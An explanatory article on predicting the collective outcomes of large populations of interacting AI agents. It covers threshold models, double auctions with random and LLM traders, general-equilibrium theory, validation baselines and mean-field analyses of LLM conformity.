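# Predicting aggregate outcomes of large populations of interacting AI agents

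## The problem of getting from one agent to a population

Predicting the aggregate outcomes of AI agents means forecasting what many of them will do together, for example what average price they will arrive at, what share of them will come to hold an opinion, or whether a market in which they trade will crash. An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions for a person or a firm, such as buying a ticket or changing a price. Developers can test one agent at length before releasing it. But when thousands of agents act in the same market, each one changes the conditions the others face, and the result may be something no test of a single agent would have shown. Research on the subject draws on economics, sociology and statistical physics, which derives the properties of matter from the behaviour of its particles.

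OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an announcement of 2 December 2026, describes a task for a "dot", the company's name for its personal assistant. The dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. Suppose that a dot does this correctly in every test, that 10,000 customers of one store bought the television and have such an assistant, and that the store cuts the price for a single day to attract new buyers. If all 10,000 claims arrive that afternoon, the store owes $3 million that it had not budgeted for. It may pay, end its price-match policy, or stop holding short sales, which would leave later customers worse off. Although every assistant has behaved as tested, the outcome depends on how many assistants there are, how closely their claims coincide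 and how the store reacts, which cannot be learned from testing one assistant.

Agents that spend money for their users are new, and so far they spend little. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse, Meta's personal agent, between 8 September and 21 October 2026. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. According to Stripe, which handles Muse's payments, the agent can check out instantly at more than a million businesses. Yet Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reported that agents placed just $20 million of orders through Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026. Over the same shopping days of 2025, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of every kind, two thousand times as much. Lack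 of trust may be part of the reason. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. The companies involved are nevertheless planning for much larger volumes. Osmonbekov reported that Meta is working with Walmart and the e-commerce company Shopify on a standard that would let consumers' agents deal directly with businesses' agents.

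### Terms

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that produces text in response to a written prompt. An LLM agent is a program that uses such a model to read a description of its situation and choose an action, usually many times over. For example, an assistant that reads the store's prices every morning and decides whether to ask for a refund is an LLM agent. A population is a set of agents whose actions affect one another, directly or through a market. The 10,000 refund-seeking assistants form a population because they all claim refunds from the same store. If each assistant instead sorted a different family's photographs, they would not be a population, because their actions would not affect one another.

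An interaction rule specifies who affects whom, and how. For example, the store might honour the first 5,000 claims and then end its policy. An aggregate outcome is a property of the whole population, such as the share of claims that succeed. Under that rule, half of the 10,000 claims succeed, even though every assistant files a correct claim.

An agent's response function is the probability that it takes each possible action, given what it reads. If an assistant asks for a refund in 190 of 200 trials when the price has dropped by $300, and in 20 of 200 when it has dropped by $5, its probability of asking is about 0.95 for the larger drop and 0.10 for the smaller. Feedback occurs when the agents' actions change what the agents read next. If a wave of refund requests leads the store to put its price back up, an assistant that checks an hour later finds nothing to claim, so the wave shrinks.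 Feedback can also amplify a wave, as in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when falling share prices in the United States set off further automated selling.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. For example, two shops might each buy the same kettle model for $20 and sell it to customers who always go to the cheaper shop. If both charge $20, neither can gain by changing its price, since a higher price would lose every customer and a lower one would lose money on every sale.

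### Granovetter's two crowds

Even very good knowledge of each member of a population may not be enough to predict what the population will do, as an example from sociology shows. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. The risk of arrest falls as the riot grows, and thresholds differ because people differ in how much they fear arrest and in what they would get out of a riot.

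Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99, with one person at each threshold. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. One more person joins at each step until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but no one will join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. Ninety-nine of the hundred people are the same in both crowds. The average threshold has moved from 49.50 to 49.51, too little for any survey of attitudes to detect. Granovetter observed that newspapers would describe a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. Both reports would be wrong about the people, because the difference in outcome came entirely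 from the way their decisions combined.

The process has an exact mathematical form. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that is rioting at step t, and let F(x) be the share whose thresholds are no higher than x. If 60% are rioting now, the share rioting at the next step must be the share with thresholds of 60% or less. In general,

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)],

and the riot stops growing at the first value of r for which F(r) = r. Anyone who knows F exactly can therefore calculate the outcome. The average of the thresholds is no substitute for F.

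That result might depend entirely on the contrived assumption that the crowd has exactly one person at every threshold, so Granovetter also tried normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25, varying only the standard deviation. As the standard deviation rises towards about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Just past that value, it jumps to nearly 100. At the critical standard deviation, the curve of F only just touches the line F(r) = r at its low crossing point. A slightly larger standard deviation lifts the curve clear of the line there, and the riot grows until almost everybody has joined. The critical standard deviation is a tipping point, a value of some condition at which a small change moves the population to a very different outcome.

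Chance adds a further difficulty. Suppose that the thresholds in a large city are spread evenly, as in the crowd where everyone riots, and that crowds of 100 form at random. The probability that a crowd contains nobody with threshold 0 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, in which case no one riots. About another 14% of crowds contain exactly one person with threshold 0 and nobody with threshold 1, so only that person riots. More than half of the crowds therefore have at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd with the city's average mix of people, and the best possible forecast for the next crowd is a set of probabilities.

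Some outcomes are less fragile. Granovetter also ran simulations in which people gave more weight to their friends' behaviour than to strangers'. In the crowd that lacked a person with threshold 1, the riot still rarely grew beyond five or ten people. In the crowd where all 100 had joined, almost any pattern of friendship changed the result, and under most of the patterns tried, the most common outcome was a single rioter. A forecaster who knew nothing about the friendships would have been nearly right about the first crowd and badly wrong about the second.

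### The micro-to-macro problem

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) describe getting from the behaviour of individuals to the behaviour of the whole as the classic micro-to-macro problem of the social sciences and statistical physics. A physicist may know how each atom in a piece of iron responds to its neighbours and still have to work out the temperature below which the whole piece becomes a magnet, because no single atom has such a temperature. In sociology, Granovetter complained that researchers put most of their effort into explaining why people hold the norms and preferences they do, and assumed that collective behaviour needed no further explanation. He argued that explaining collective behaviour usually requires knowing people's preferences, but also requires a model of how those preferences interact.

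For human populations, individual responses are hard to measure, and it is also hard to predict the aggregate outcome from them. Outside small experiments, researchers must infer individual responses from records of what people did, and people may behave differently in a laboratory than elsewhere. An experimenter also cannot put the same person in the same situation 200 times, because the person remembers the earlier trials.

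LLM agents remove much of this difficulty. Baumann and Starnini described a situation to a language model in a prompt, asked for a yes-or-no decision, and repeated the query 200 times for each version of the situation, with no memory carried over between queries. The share of yes answers, f, estimates the probability that the agent says yes, with a standard error of √(f(1 − f)/200), which is at most about 0.035. A measured share of 0.50 therefore has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.57. The experimenter can change one part of the prompt while holding the rest fixed. A population can then be built from copies of the same agent and given the same prompts, so the difference between laboratory and real-life conditions largely disappears.

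It disappears only to the extent that the prompts are the same. The agents that Baumann and Starnini measured ran on one small open model, with a one-sentence role and no memory. Agents in ordinary use may remember past dealings, have a more elaborate persona and know something about whom they are dealing with, and each of these can change their responses. An assistant that remembers that the store refused its last claim may act differently from the one its developer tested with an empty memory. Anything that influences the agent but wasn't measured could cause errors in the forecast.

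Granovetter's difficulty depends on differences between people, but it also arises with copies of a single agent, because an LLM agent's response is probabilistic and two copies that read identical text may choose differently. In the setting that Baumann and Starnini studied, agents decide whether to pass on a post as more of their contacts share it, and each agent behaves as if it had drawn a threshold at random beforehand. A population of identical agents therefore resembles a crowd gathered at random in Granovetter's city. The forecaster can know the distribution of thresholds very well without knowing which thresholds are present in a particular population.

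### Three ways to make a forecast

One way to predict the aggregate outcome is to calculate it from the response function of a single agent. The forecaster measures this function and puts it into an equation like Granovetter's r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], with further terms for who is in contact with whom. After solving the equation once, the forecaster can solve it again for a larger population or a different starting point without querying the model again.

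Another approach is to reason from equilibrium. The forecaster starts from what the participants want and looks for sets of choices that nobody would abandon alone, without following the steps that lead there. In Granovetter's crowd with every threshold from 0 to 99, the only equilibrium is a riot of all 100 people. The crowd without a threshold of 1 has two equilibria. One is a single rioter, since nobody else will join just one person. The other is a riot of all 100, since even the most cautious member would see 99 others rioting and have no reason to leave. The riot stops at one person only because nobody was rioting at the start. The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked on similar models at about the same time, also solved for equilibria, and *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes his primary finding as the possibility of several equilibria. A forecaster using this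 approach therefore needs another basis for choosing among them.

The remaining method is to simulate the population by letting the agents act on one another and recording what happens. The simulation can use the real agents or stand-ins that need less computation and imitate the agents' recorded choices. In their full simulations, Baumann and Starnini placed an LLM agent at each of 1,000 points in a network and queried the model for every decision. They ran the population 100 times from each starting condition because, close to a tipping point, sharing spread through most of the network in some runs and died out in others, even with the same agents and the same number of initial sharers.

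## Choosing what to forecast and what a forecast must beat

Before choosing a method, a forecaster has to decide which feature of the outcome to predict, because some features need far more computation than others and some depend far more on the agents. Suppose that the store with 10,000 refund-seeking assistants simulates its one-day sale many times. It might want to learn any of five things:

- an average, such as the mean number of claims;
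- a distribution of outcomes, meaning the probability of each possible number of claims;
- which of several equilibria the population reaches, for example whether the store ends up holding frequent short sales or none at all;
- a tipping point, such as the price cut above which claims arrive in a wave;
- a rare extreme, such as a day on which refunds bankrupt the store.

A good forecast of one quantity may be a poor guide to another. For example, if half of the runs end with 10,000 claims and half with none, the average is 5,000, but no run ends with 5,000 claims.

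### How many runs each target needs

Estimating an average usually takes the fewest runs. If the number of claims varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 500, the mean of n runs has a standard error of 500/√n, so 100 runs give the average to within about 100 claims, with 95% confidence. Estimating the tail of the distribution takes more runs, for example if the store wants to know the number of claims it would exceed on only one sale day in 20. Only about five of 100 runs will lie above that number, so one or two odd runs can change the estimate a lot. With 1,000 runs, about 50 will lie above it, and a few odd runs will have less effect.

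If the population can settle into either of two equilibria, the forecaster counts how often each occurs in repeated runs. When both are about equally likely, 100 runs give the probability of each to within 10 percentage points, and 1,000 runs give it to within three.

To find a tipping point, the forecaster must also vary the condition. Trying 20 sizes of price cut, with 100 runs at each, takes 2,000 runs. Repeatedly halving the range takes fewer runs. If a $10 cut never sets off a wave and a $330 cut always does, 100 runs at $170 show which half of the range contains the tipping point. Five such steps narrow the range to $10 and take 500 runs. The last steps may need extra runs, since close to a tipping point the same population can produce a wave in some runs and not in others.

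Rare extremes take the most runs to forecast. If n independent runs contain no crash, the 95% upper bound on p, the probability of a crash in one run, is the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 5%. For small p, this bound is roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 3,000 runs without a crash, the forecaster can therefore be 95% confident only that the probability is below about 0.1% per run. If each run represents one trading day, that is about one crash every four years. Ruling out a rate as high as one crash every 40 years, at the same confidence, would take about 30,000 runs without a crash. The bound applies only to the simulated market, so more runs will not help if the simulation omits whatever causes real crashes.

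### When the rules do most of the work

Some outcomes depend so little on the agents that a forecaster can predict them fairly well from the rules of the market. The best-known evidence comes from the double auction, the system that most stock exchanges use. Buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens whenever a bid meets an ask. Economists measure the result by its allocative efficiency, which is the traders' total gains as a share of the largest total possible. If a buyer values an item at $3 and it costs the seller $1, a trade between them creates a gain of $2 whatever the price.

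Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that chose prices at random. Each market had 12 traders and allowed prices from 1 to 200, as Ladley (2012) describes in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. The programs' only constraint was that they could not offer to trade at a loss. A buyer who valued the item at 120 bid a random amount up to 120, and a seller whose cost was 50 asked for a random amount between 50 and 200. The programs had no memory and no strategy for increasing their profit, yet efficiency came close to 99%, about the same as with business students. Without the constraint, efficiency was 90% or less. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalled that he and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result.

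The explanation is statistical. Buyers with high values bid more on average, and sellers with low costs ask for less, so the pairs with the most to gain tend to trade early. Efficiency falls mainly when a buyer with a low value or a seller with a high cost trades before a better-placed one. Sunder described a simple auction with one good buyer, one good seller and an unlimited number of rivals with lower values or higher costs, in which expected efficiency never falls below about 80%.

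Critics have disputed how much of this comes from the rules. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, pointed out that an exchange can stop buyers from spending money they do not have, but not from paying more than an item is worth to them, because that value is private. Refusing to trade at a loss is therefore a behaviour of the traders, although Gode and Sunder treated it as part of the market. Gjerstad and Shachat also showed that prices in the random markets do not settle. The median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53, against 1.70 in markets with human traders. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, found that when supply and demand are not mirror images, even the average price can differ significantly from the equilibrium price.

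Efficiency itself depends on whether the auction clears old offers after each trade. Gode and Sunder deleted all outstanding bids and asks after every trade, so traders kept getting new chances to name a price. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari simulated 200 random traders with and without this rule in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior* (2008). Mean efficiency was 91% with the rule and 50% without it, when each trader named only one price. In *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, traders who learn do much better than random ones when old offers stay in place, and slightly worse when each trade clears them. So how much a forecaster needs to know about the traders depends on the auction's rules, as well as on whether the target is efficiency or price.

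### LLM agents in a double auction

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites the random traders to argue that market rules matter even more when the traders are software with opaque strategies. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), Struski, Swistak and colleagues tested how well a double auction works with such traders by repeating the economist Vernon Smith's classic experiment with human traders, published in 1962. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the March 2026 versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini.

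Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all running on the same model. The buyers' values and the sellers' costs both ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25. The equilibrium was therefore six trades at $2.00, with total gains of $7.50. In each turn, the market program picked one agent at random from those that had not yet traded and showed it the best current bid and ask, its own value or cost, and the history of offers. The agent could name a better price or stay silent. A round lasted up to 300 turns, each market ran for five rounds, and Struski and colleagues ran ten markets per model. In the table, price dispersion is the standard deviation of trade prices around $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

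| Traders | Efficiency in rounds 1 to 5 | Price dispersion, round 1 | Price dispersion, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79%, 86%, 89%, 89%, 91% | 27.6 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83%, 70%, 66%, 58%, 72% | 24.7 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47%, 59%, 56%, 36%, 67% | 20.1 | 15.6 |
| People (Smith, 1962) | not reported | 11.8 | 3.5 |

Only the GPT-5.4-mini markets moved steadily towards equilibrium, and their final dispersion was still three times that of Smith's subjects. In their worst round, GPT-5.4 agents averaged 2.2 trades and realised about $2.70 of the possible $7.50. The smallest model did best, but Struski and colleagues cautioned that they had not designed the experiment to measure the effect of model size.

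This happened because most agents improved on the best offer by only one cent at a time, and GPT-5.4 agents rarely accepted a price until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed. Closing a $1 gap in one-cent steps takes 100 turns, but fitting six trades into 300 turns allows an average of only 50 turns per trade. Random traders avoid this because they often offer much more than they need to, which closes the gap at once.

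These results count against the idea that good rules make a market efficient whoever is trading. Random traders got nearly all of their efficiency from the rules and a refusal to lose money, but GPT-5.4 agents instructed never to trade at a loss left more than half of the gains unrealised in two of the five rounds. They also held out for the last cent more than people or random programs do. However, longer rounds would probably have produced more trades, as Struski and colleagues acknowledged. They also did not run random traders under their own rules, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the auction itself. The result may not carry over to other auctions either. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulated repeated double auctions in which households trade electricity, and found that LLM agents traded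 more than random bidders in the early rounds.

Rules may still be the easiest thing to change. If an exchange required every new offer to improve on the last by at least ten cents, the number of steps would fall to a tenth. But a designer would think of that rule only after observing how the agents bargain, and would then have to test whether they found another way to hold out.

### What rationality leaves open

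A forecaster might instead assume that the agents are rational and work out what rational agents would do together. A famous result in economics shows that little follows from that assumption alone. The result concerns an exchange economy, where people start with goods and trade them. A rational person has consistent preferences and chooses the best bundle of goods they can afford. Their excess demand for a good is the amount they want minus the amount they own. Prices are in equilibrium when each good's excess demands add up to zero across all people.

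Sonnenschein (1972), in *Market Excess Demand Functions*, proved the first version of what became the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem. Toda and Walsh (2024), in *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium*, give the stronger version that Gérard Debreu proved in 1974. Take any function that assigns a total excess demand to each set of prices, as long as it meets three conditions:

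- it is continuous, so that small changes in price never make demand jump;
- it depends only on relative prices, so that doubling every price changes nothing;
- it obeys Walras's law, under which the total value of excess demand is always zero because people spend exactly what their goods are worth.

Then some group of rational people, with no more members than there are goods, has exactly that total excess demand at all prices except those at which some good is almost free. A market of rational people can therefore have one equilibrium price or 51. Even with only one equilibrium, prices that rise with excess demand may circle it forever without reaching it, as Buchner (2025) notes in *Critical Mathematical Economics and Progressive Computer Science*.

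An example from Toda and Walsh shows how this can happen with only two people. Suppose each has ten apples and ten pears. One gives pears nine times as much weight as apples, and the other does the reverse. For both, the benefit of one more fruit of either kind falls linearly with the number they already have, reaching zero at 15. There are then three equilibrium prices for a pear, at about 0.31, 1 and 3.25 apples. At a price of 1, the pear lover swaps four apples for four pears. At 3.25, the pear lover gives up almost five apples for one and a half pears, and at 0.31 the apple lover gets an equally bad deal. Even a forecaster who knew both people's preferences exactly couldn't tell from them which of these trades would happen.

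This happens because a price change also changes how rich people are. When the price of pears rises, anyone who owns pears is better off and may want to keep more of them despite the higher price. If the benefit of each extra fruit were instead inversely proportional to the number already held, the example would have a single equilibrium, at a price of 1.

The problem remains even when everyone has similar preferences. *Second-Order, Dissipative Tâtonnement* (2011) reports that Kirman and Koch later extended the theorem to consumers with almost identical preferences. So shopping agents that run on the same model could still produce an unusual total demand if their users had different budgets.

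The theorem shows that for any given total demand, some rational population produces it, but it does not show that such populations are common. Toda and Walsh list restrictions that the theorem does not cover, such as limits on how sharply the benefit of extra consumption falls or on how preferences and possessions are related. Some of these restrictions guarantee a single equilibrium. Brown and Matzkin (1996), in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold*, showed that rationality has testable consequences for anyone who can observe each person's income as well as prices and total supplies. With AI agents, the forecaster may also be able to measure each agent's demand directly. Adding up the measured demands gives the possible equilibria, but predicting which one the market reaches still requires a model of how prices adjust.

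### Screening out results that need no behaviour

A simulation may reproduce a well-known pattern only because its accounting makes any other result nearly impossible. Matching the pattern is then no evidence that the simulated agents behave realistically. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) proposes that, before using a pattern to validate a simulation, researchers replace the agents' decisions with a policy that contains no behaviour, such as tossing a coin, and check whether the pattern still appears.

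Itkin applied the test to EconAgent, a simulated economy in which LLM agents, playing households, decide each month whether to work and how much to consume. The EconAgent paper had reported that the simulation reproduces two regularities of real economies. The first is Okun's law, the tendency of unemployment to rise when a country's output falls. In EconAgent, the correlation between output and unemployment was −0.918. The second is the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to be lower when unemployment is higher. The correlation between unemployment and wage inflation in EconAgent was −0.619.

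Okun's law failed the test because, in EconAgent, it follows from how the model defines its quantities. EconAgent calculates output almost entirely from the number of households at work, so when fewer work, output falls and unemployment rises. When Itkin let each household decide whether to work by tossing a fair coin, the correlation was −0.998, even stronger than with the language model.

The Phillips curve passed the test. Wages in EconAgent respond to the imbalance between supply and demand for goods, and employment has no direct effect on them, so the correlation has to come from households' choices. Itkin replaced the households with a simple statistical model. The correlation averaged −0.57, close to the published value, when the simulated households were more willing to work as prices rose, and it almost disappeared when their willingness to work did not follow prices.

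Gode and Sunder's random traders are in effect the same test applied to the double auction. The dispute over them shows that a researcher must choose the behaviour-free policy carefully, because a random trader that never accepts a loss already has one economically important behaviour. Running the test with and without that constraint shows how much of the result depends on it.

### Baselines

A pattern that passes the screen may still be easy to predict without modelling the population. A forecast based on such a model should therefore beat three simple alternatives to justify the extra work.

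The no-change baseline predicts that the next outcome will equal the last. If the store received 300 claims during its previous sale, the forecast for the next one is 300. This works well while conditions are stable but fails at a tipping point, so a fair comparison has to include periods when conditions changed.

The no-interaction baseline uses measurements of a single agent but ignores how agents affect one another. If an assistant asks for a refund with probability 0.95 after a $300 price cut, the baseline forecast for 10,000 assistants is 9,500 claims. The true number may be far lower if early claims lead the store to end its policy. A population model that can't beat this baseline either misrepresents the interactions or models interactions too weak to matter.

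The population-average baseline treats every agent as a copy of the average one. Suppose half the assistants claim a refund for any price cut above $100, and the other half only for cuts above $300. The average threshold is $200, so after a $150 cut this baseline predicts no claims, but 5,000 assistants would file one. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, criticised macroeconomists for a similar shortcut, arguing that modelling a varied group as a single representative person usually leads to misleading conclusions. The baseline is harder to beat when all the agents are alike and see the same information.

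The measure of success has to suit the target as well. If a market crashes on one day in 1,000, a forecaster who always predicts no crash will be right 99.9% of the time but will never give a useful warning. It is better to compare a crash forecast with a constant probability of 0.1% per day. To beat that, a forecaster has to assign higher probabilities to days with crashes than to other days, without raising the average probability far above the true rate.

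## Measuring one agent and computing what a well-mixed group will do

Forecasting from a single agent is easiest when the population is well mixed, meaning that every agent sees, or may meet, every other. Suppose the store asks 50 assistants to choose Saturday or Sunday for their users to collect a television. It shows each assistant what the other 49 have chosen so far, and any assistant can switch. If almost all of them settle on the same day, the store will have a long queue. To predict whether that will happen, the store can measure how a single assistant responds to the others' choices, then calculate what 50 of them would do together.

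### Measuring the response function

The store can test an assistant as Baumann and Starnini tested theirs, with 200 separate queries for each version of a prompt. It writes the prompt that the assistants will read in the group, including the list of the others' choices, and varies only how many of the other 49 have chosen Saturday. This gives an estimated probability of choosing Saturday for each version, again with a standard error of at most 0.035. The store then fits a curve to these estimates to get probabilities for the numbers between those it tested. The fitted curve can be more precise than any single measurement because it uses the data from every version, but only if the curve has the right shape.

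Showing the whole list in the prompt matters because an assistant that readily copies one other assistant may respond quite differently to a list of 49. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) reports that agents' sensitivity to one neighbour at a time ranked simulated societies backwards, while their response to a whole group tracked what the societies did.

### Labels, order and wording

A language model may favour an answer because of what it is called. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, found that models choosing between "yes" and "no" strongly preferred "yes". They therefore named the options k and z and swapped the names at random between queries, so that any remaining preference for a letter would cancel out. Swapping was not enough with "yes" and "no", because the preference was so strong that agents often failed to join even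 a unanimous group when its choice was labelled "no".

In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) measured how large this effect can be. Each agent saw the yes-or-no states of four neighbours and chose its own, and De Nobili fitted a curve that separates the neighbours' influence from the agent's preference for a label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, run at the least random setting, the fit implies that an agent whose four neighbours all say no will still say yes about 94% of the time. A group of such agents will agree on yes, as the no-interaction baseline would also predict.

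Position in the list can also matter, so De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, shuffled the list of agents before every query. Wording is harder to control because there is no natural set of wordings to average over. In the 2025 study, two of five versions of the prompt gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve, and one changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's curve to a lesser extent. A forecaster can at least repeat the measurement with several wordings and see how much the forecast changes.

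Removing a bias is right only if the population will not have it. If the assistants will always read the words "Saturday" and "Sunday", a preference for Saturday will affect what they do, and the forecast should include it.

### An experiment on following the majority

De Marzo and colleagues studied groups choosing between two options when there was no reason to prefer either. They used ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, and all the agents in a group ran on the same model. Half of each group started with one option and half with the other. At every step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of its "friends" with their current choices, and asked which option it would support. The agents had no memory, did not see their own current choice and were not told to agree.

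De Marzo and colleagues ran 20 groups of 50 agents per model and stopped each run once its agents had chosen ten times on average. Every GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus group reached complete agreement, but no GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku group did. Llama 3 70B groups moved towards agreement but had not reached it when the runs stopped.

To explain these differences, they measured each model's response function. Let m be the average opinion, counting each agent with the first option as +1 and each with the second as −1. If 30 of 50 agents hold the first option, m = (30 − 20)/50 = 0.2. The probability that an agent chooses the first option was close to

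P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random whatever the others do, and when β is very large, it joins even the smallest majority. The curve fitted nine of the ten models well. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go slightly against small majorities.

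Measuring β takes few queries compared with running a simulation. If the forecaster tests each option at leads of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, with 200 queries for each combination, a β near 1 will have a standard error of about 0.06.

### Calculating the outcome

The mean-field approximation replaces each agent's separate interactions with the average state of the population. This loses almost nothing here, because every agent sees the whole list. It loses more in a piece of iron, where an atom responds mainly to its neighbours. Itkin proved for a simple class of agents that, when they all respond to the same population-wide average, the calculation gives the expected next state exactly, and chance deviations shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. If each agent instead misreads the average in its own way, a curved response function can leave an error that does not shrink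 as the population grows.

When the average opinion is m, an agent that updates picks the first option with probability P(m) and the second with probability 1 − P(m). Its expected opinion is therefore 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh(βm). The group's average drifts towards this value and stops drifting when the two are equal:

m* = tanh(βm*).

This is the same kind of condition as Granovetter's F(r) = r. If 75% of agents start on one side, m = 0.5. With β = 0.8, putting 0.5 into the right-hand side gives 0.38, putting in 0.38 gives 0.30, and repeating this brings the average down to zero, so the majority disappears. With β = 1.5, even a small lead of m = 0.1 grows to 0.15, then 0.22, then 0.32, and eventually settles at 0.86. About 93% of the agents then hold the same option, which for the store means 46 or 47 of the 50 televisions are collected on one day.

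| Majority force β | Chance that an agent joins a majority of 30 in 50 | Equilibrium average m* | Agents in the final majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 58% | 0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 0.86 | 93% |
| 2.0 | 69% | 0.96 | 98% |
| 3.5 | 80% | 0.998 | 99.9% |

The boundary between an even split and a lasting majority is β = 1. For small m, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so a small lead grows if β is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. The equilibrium majority grows quickly as β rises above 1, and at β = 1.1 it already includes three quarters of the agents. A forecaster who measures β as 1.0 with a standard error of 0.06 therefore can't tell whether to expect an even split or a majority of three to one.

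Even when the equilibrium is zero, a small group can be unevenly split at any given moment. With β = 0.8 and 50 agents, chance typically produces splits of about 32 to 18, and the majority repeatedly disappears and reverses. With 1,000 agents, a typical split is about 535 to 465. When β is above 1, the calculation predicts that a majority will form but not which option it will favour. From an even start, either is equally likely.

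### When everyone agrees

A group with β = 1.5 keeps a few dissenters, because each agent that updates still has some chance of picking the less popular option. In a unanimous group, that chance is approximately e^(−2β). Among N agents, the expected number of dissenters is then about N·e^(−2β), which is less than one when

β > (ln N)/2.

De Marzo and colleagues reached the same threshold by working out when chance fluctuations are large enough to carry the group from m* to complete agreement. The threshold is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. The time needed to agree grows only logarithmically with N above the threshold but exponentially below it, so a large group below the threshold will in practice never agree completely.

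The threshold is approximate because the derivation gives (ln 2N)/2 before dropping a constant. Keeping the constant would raise the threshold by 0.35 and, for a model with a fixed β, halve the largest group able to agree.

To test the theory, De Marzo and colleagues measured how long simulated groups took to agree. The times for GPT-4 Turbo followed the prediction for β = 3.75 in groups of up to 1,000. However, they ran only three groups of 500 and one of 1,000, so there is little evidence at the sizes where the claim is most striking.

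### Choices that matter to the agents

Most real choices are not between k and z. The 2026 follow-up extended the calculation to 100 pairs of opinions that models may have views on, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. De Marzo and colleagues added a bias, h, to the curve:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

If β is above 1 and the bias is small enough, the group has two stable outcomes, and in one of them most members choose against the bias. Suppose β is 2 and an assistant facing an even split chooses Saturday 60% of the time, which corresponds to h = 0.1. If nearly everyone starts on Sunday, the equation predicts that about 48 of the 50 will stay there. With β = 2, the group moves to Saturday from every starting point only if the bias exceeds about 0.27. The forecaster therefore needs to know where the group starts as well as how its members respond.

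De Marzo and colleagues tested this prediction on nine models. For each model, they picked 20 opinion pairs at random and ran ten groups per pair, starting with 95% of the agents on the side opposed to the bias. The boundary calculated from single-agent measurements correctly separated the pairs whose groups stayed on that side from those whose groups moved back toward the bias. With Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the 100 pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck. This is good evidence that single-agent measurements can predict a group's behavior, at least when both use the same prompt. Changing the prompt's wording altered β and h enough to move some pairs across the boundary.

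*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) adapts the same family of models to choices among more than two options. However, the agents in all of these experiments have nothing to gain or lose. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026) quotes De Marzo as expecting that goals or rewards would make coordination easier. That seems likely when agents benefit from matching one another. But assistants whose users hate queues would have reason to avoid the popular day, so their response might fall as m rises.

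Agents may also exchange arguments instead of only their choices. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated about 10,000 groups, usually of 32 agents, in which agents sent one another short messages giving a position and a reason. A related model from physics, with separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly connections, predicted how opinions would change on new questions better than standard baselines did. This shows that simple equations can describe groups that argue. But El and colleagues estimated the model's parameters from opinion changes inside the groups, so it remains unclear whether testing an agent alone could have provided them.

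### Critical group size

For most models in the 2025 study, β fell as the group grew, while the threshold for complete agreement rose. De Marzo and colleagues define the critical group size as the size at which the two meet. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tried. In another simulation, they split a group of 150 Llama 3 70B agents by opinion when it failed to agree, then did the same to each part that failed to agree. The splitting ended once the parts were small enough, and one part of 25 agents agreed quickly.

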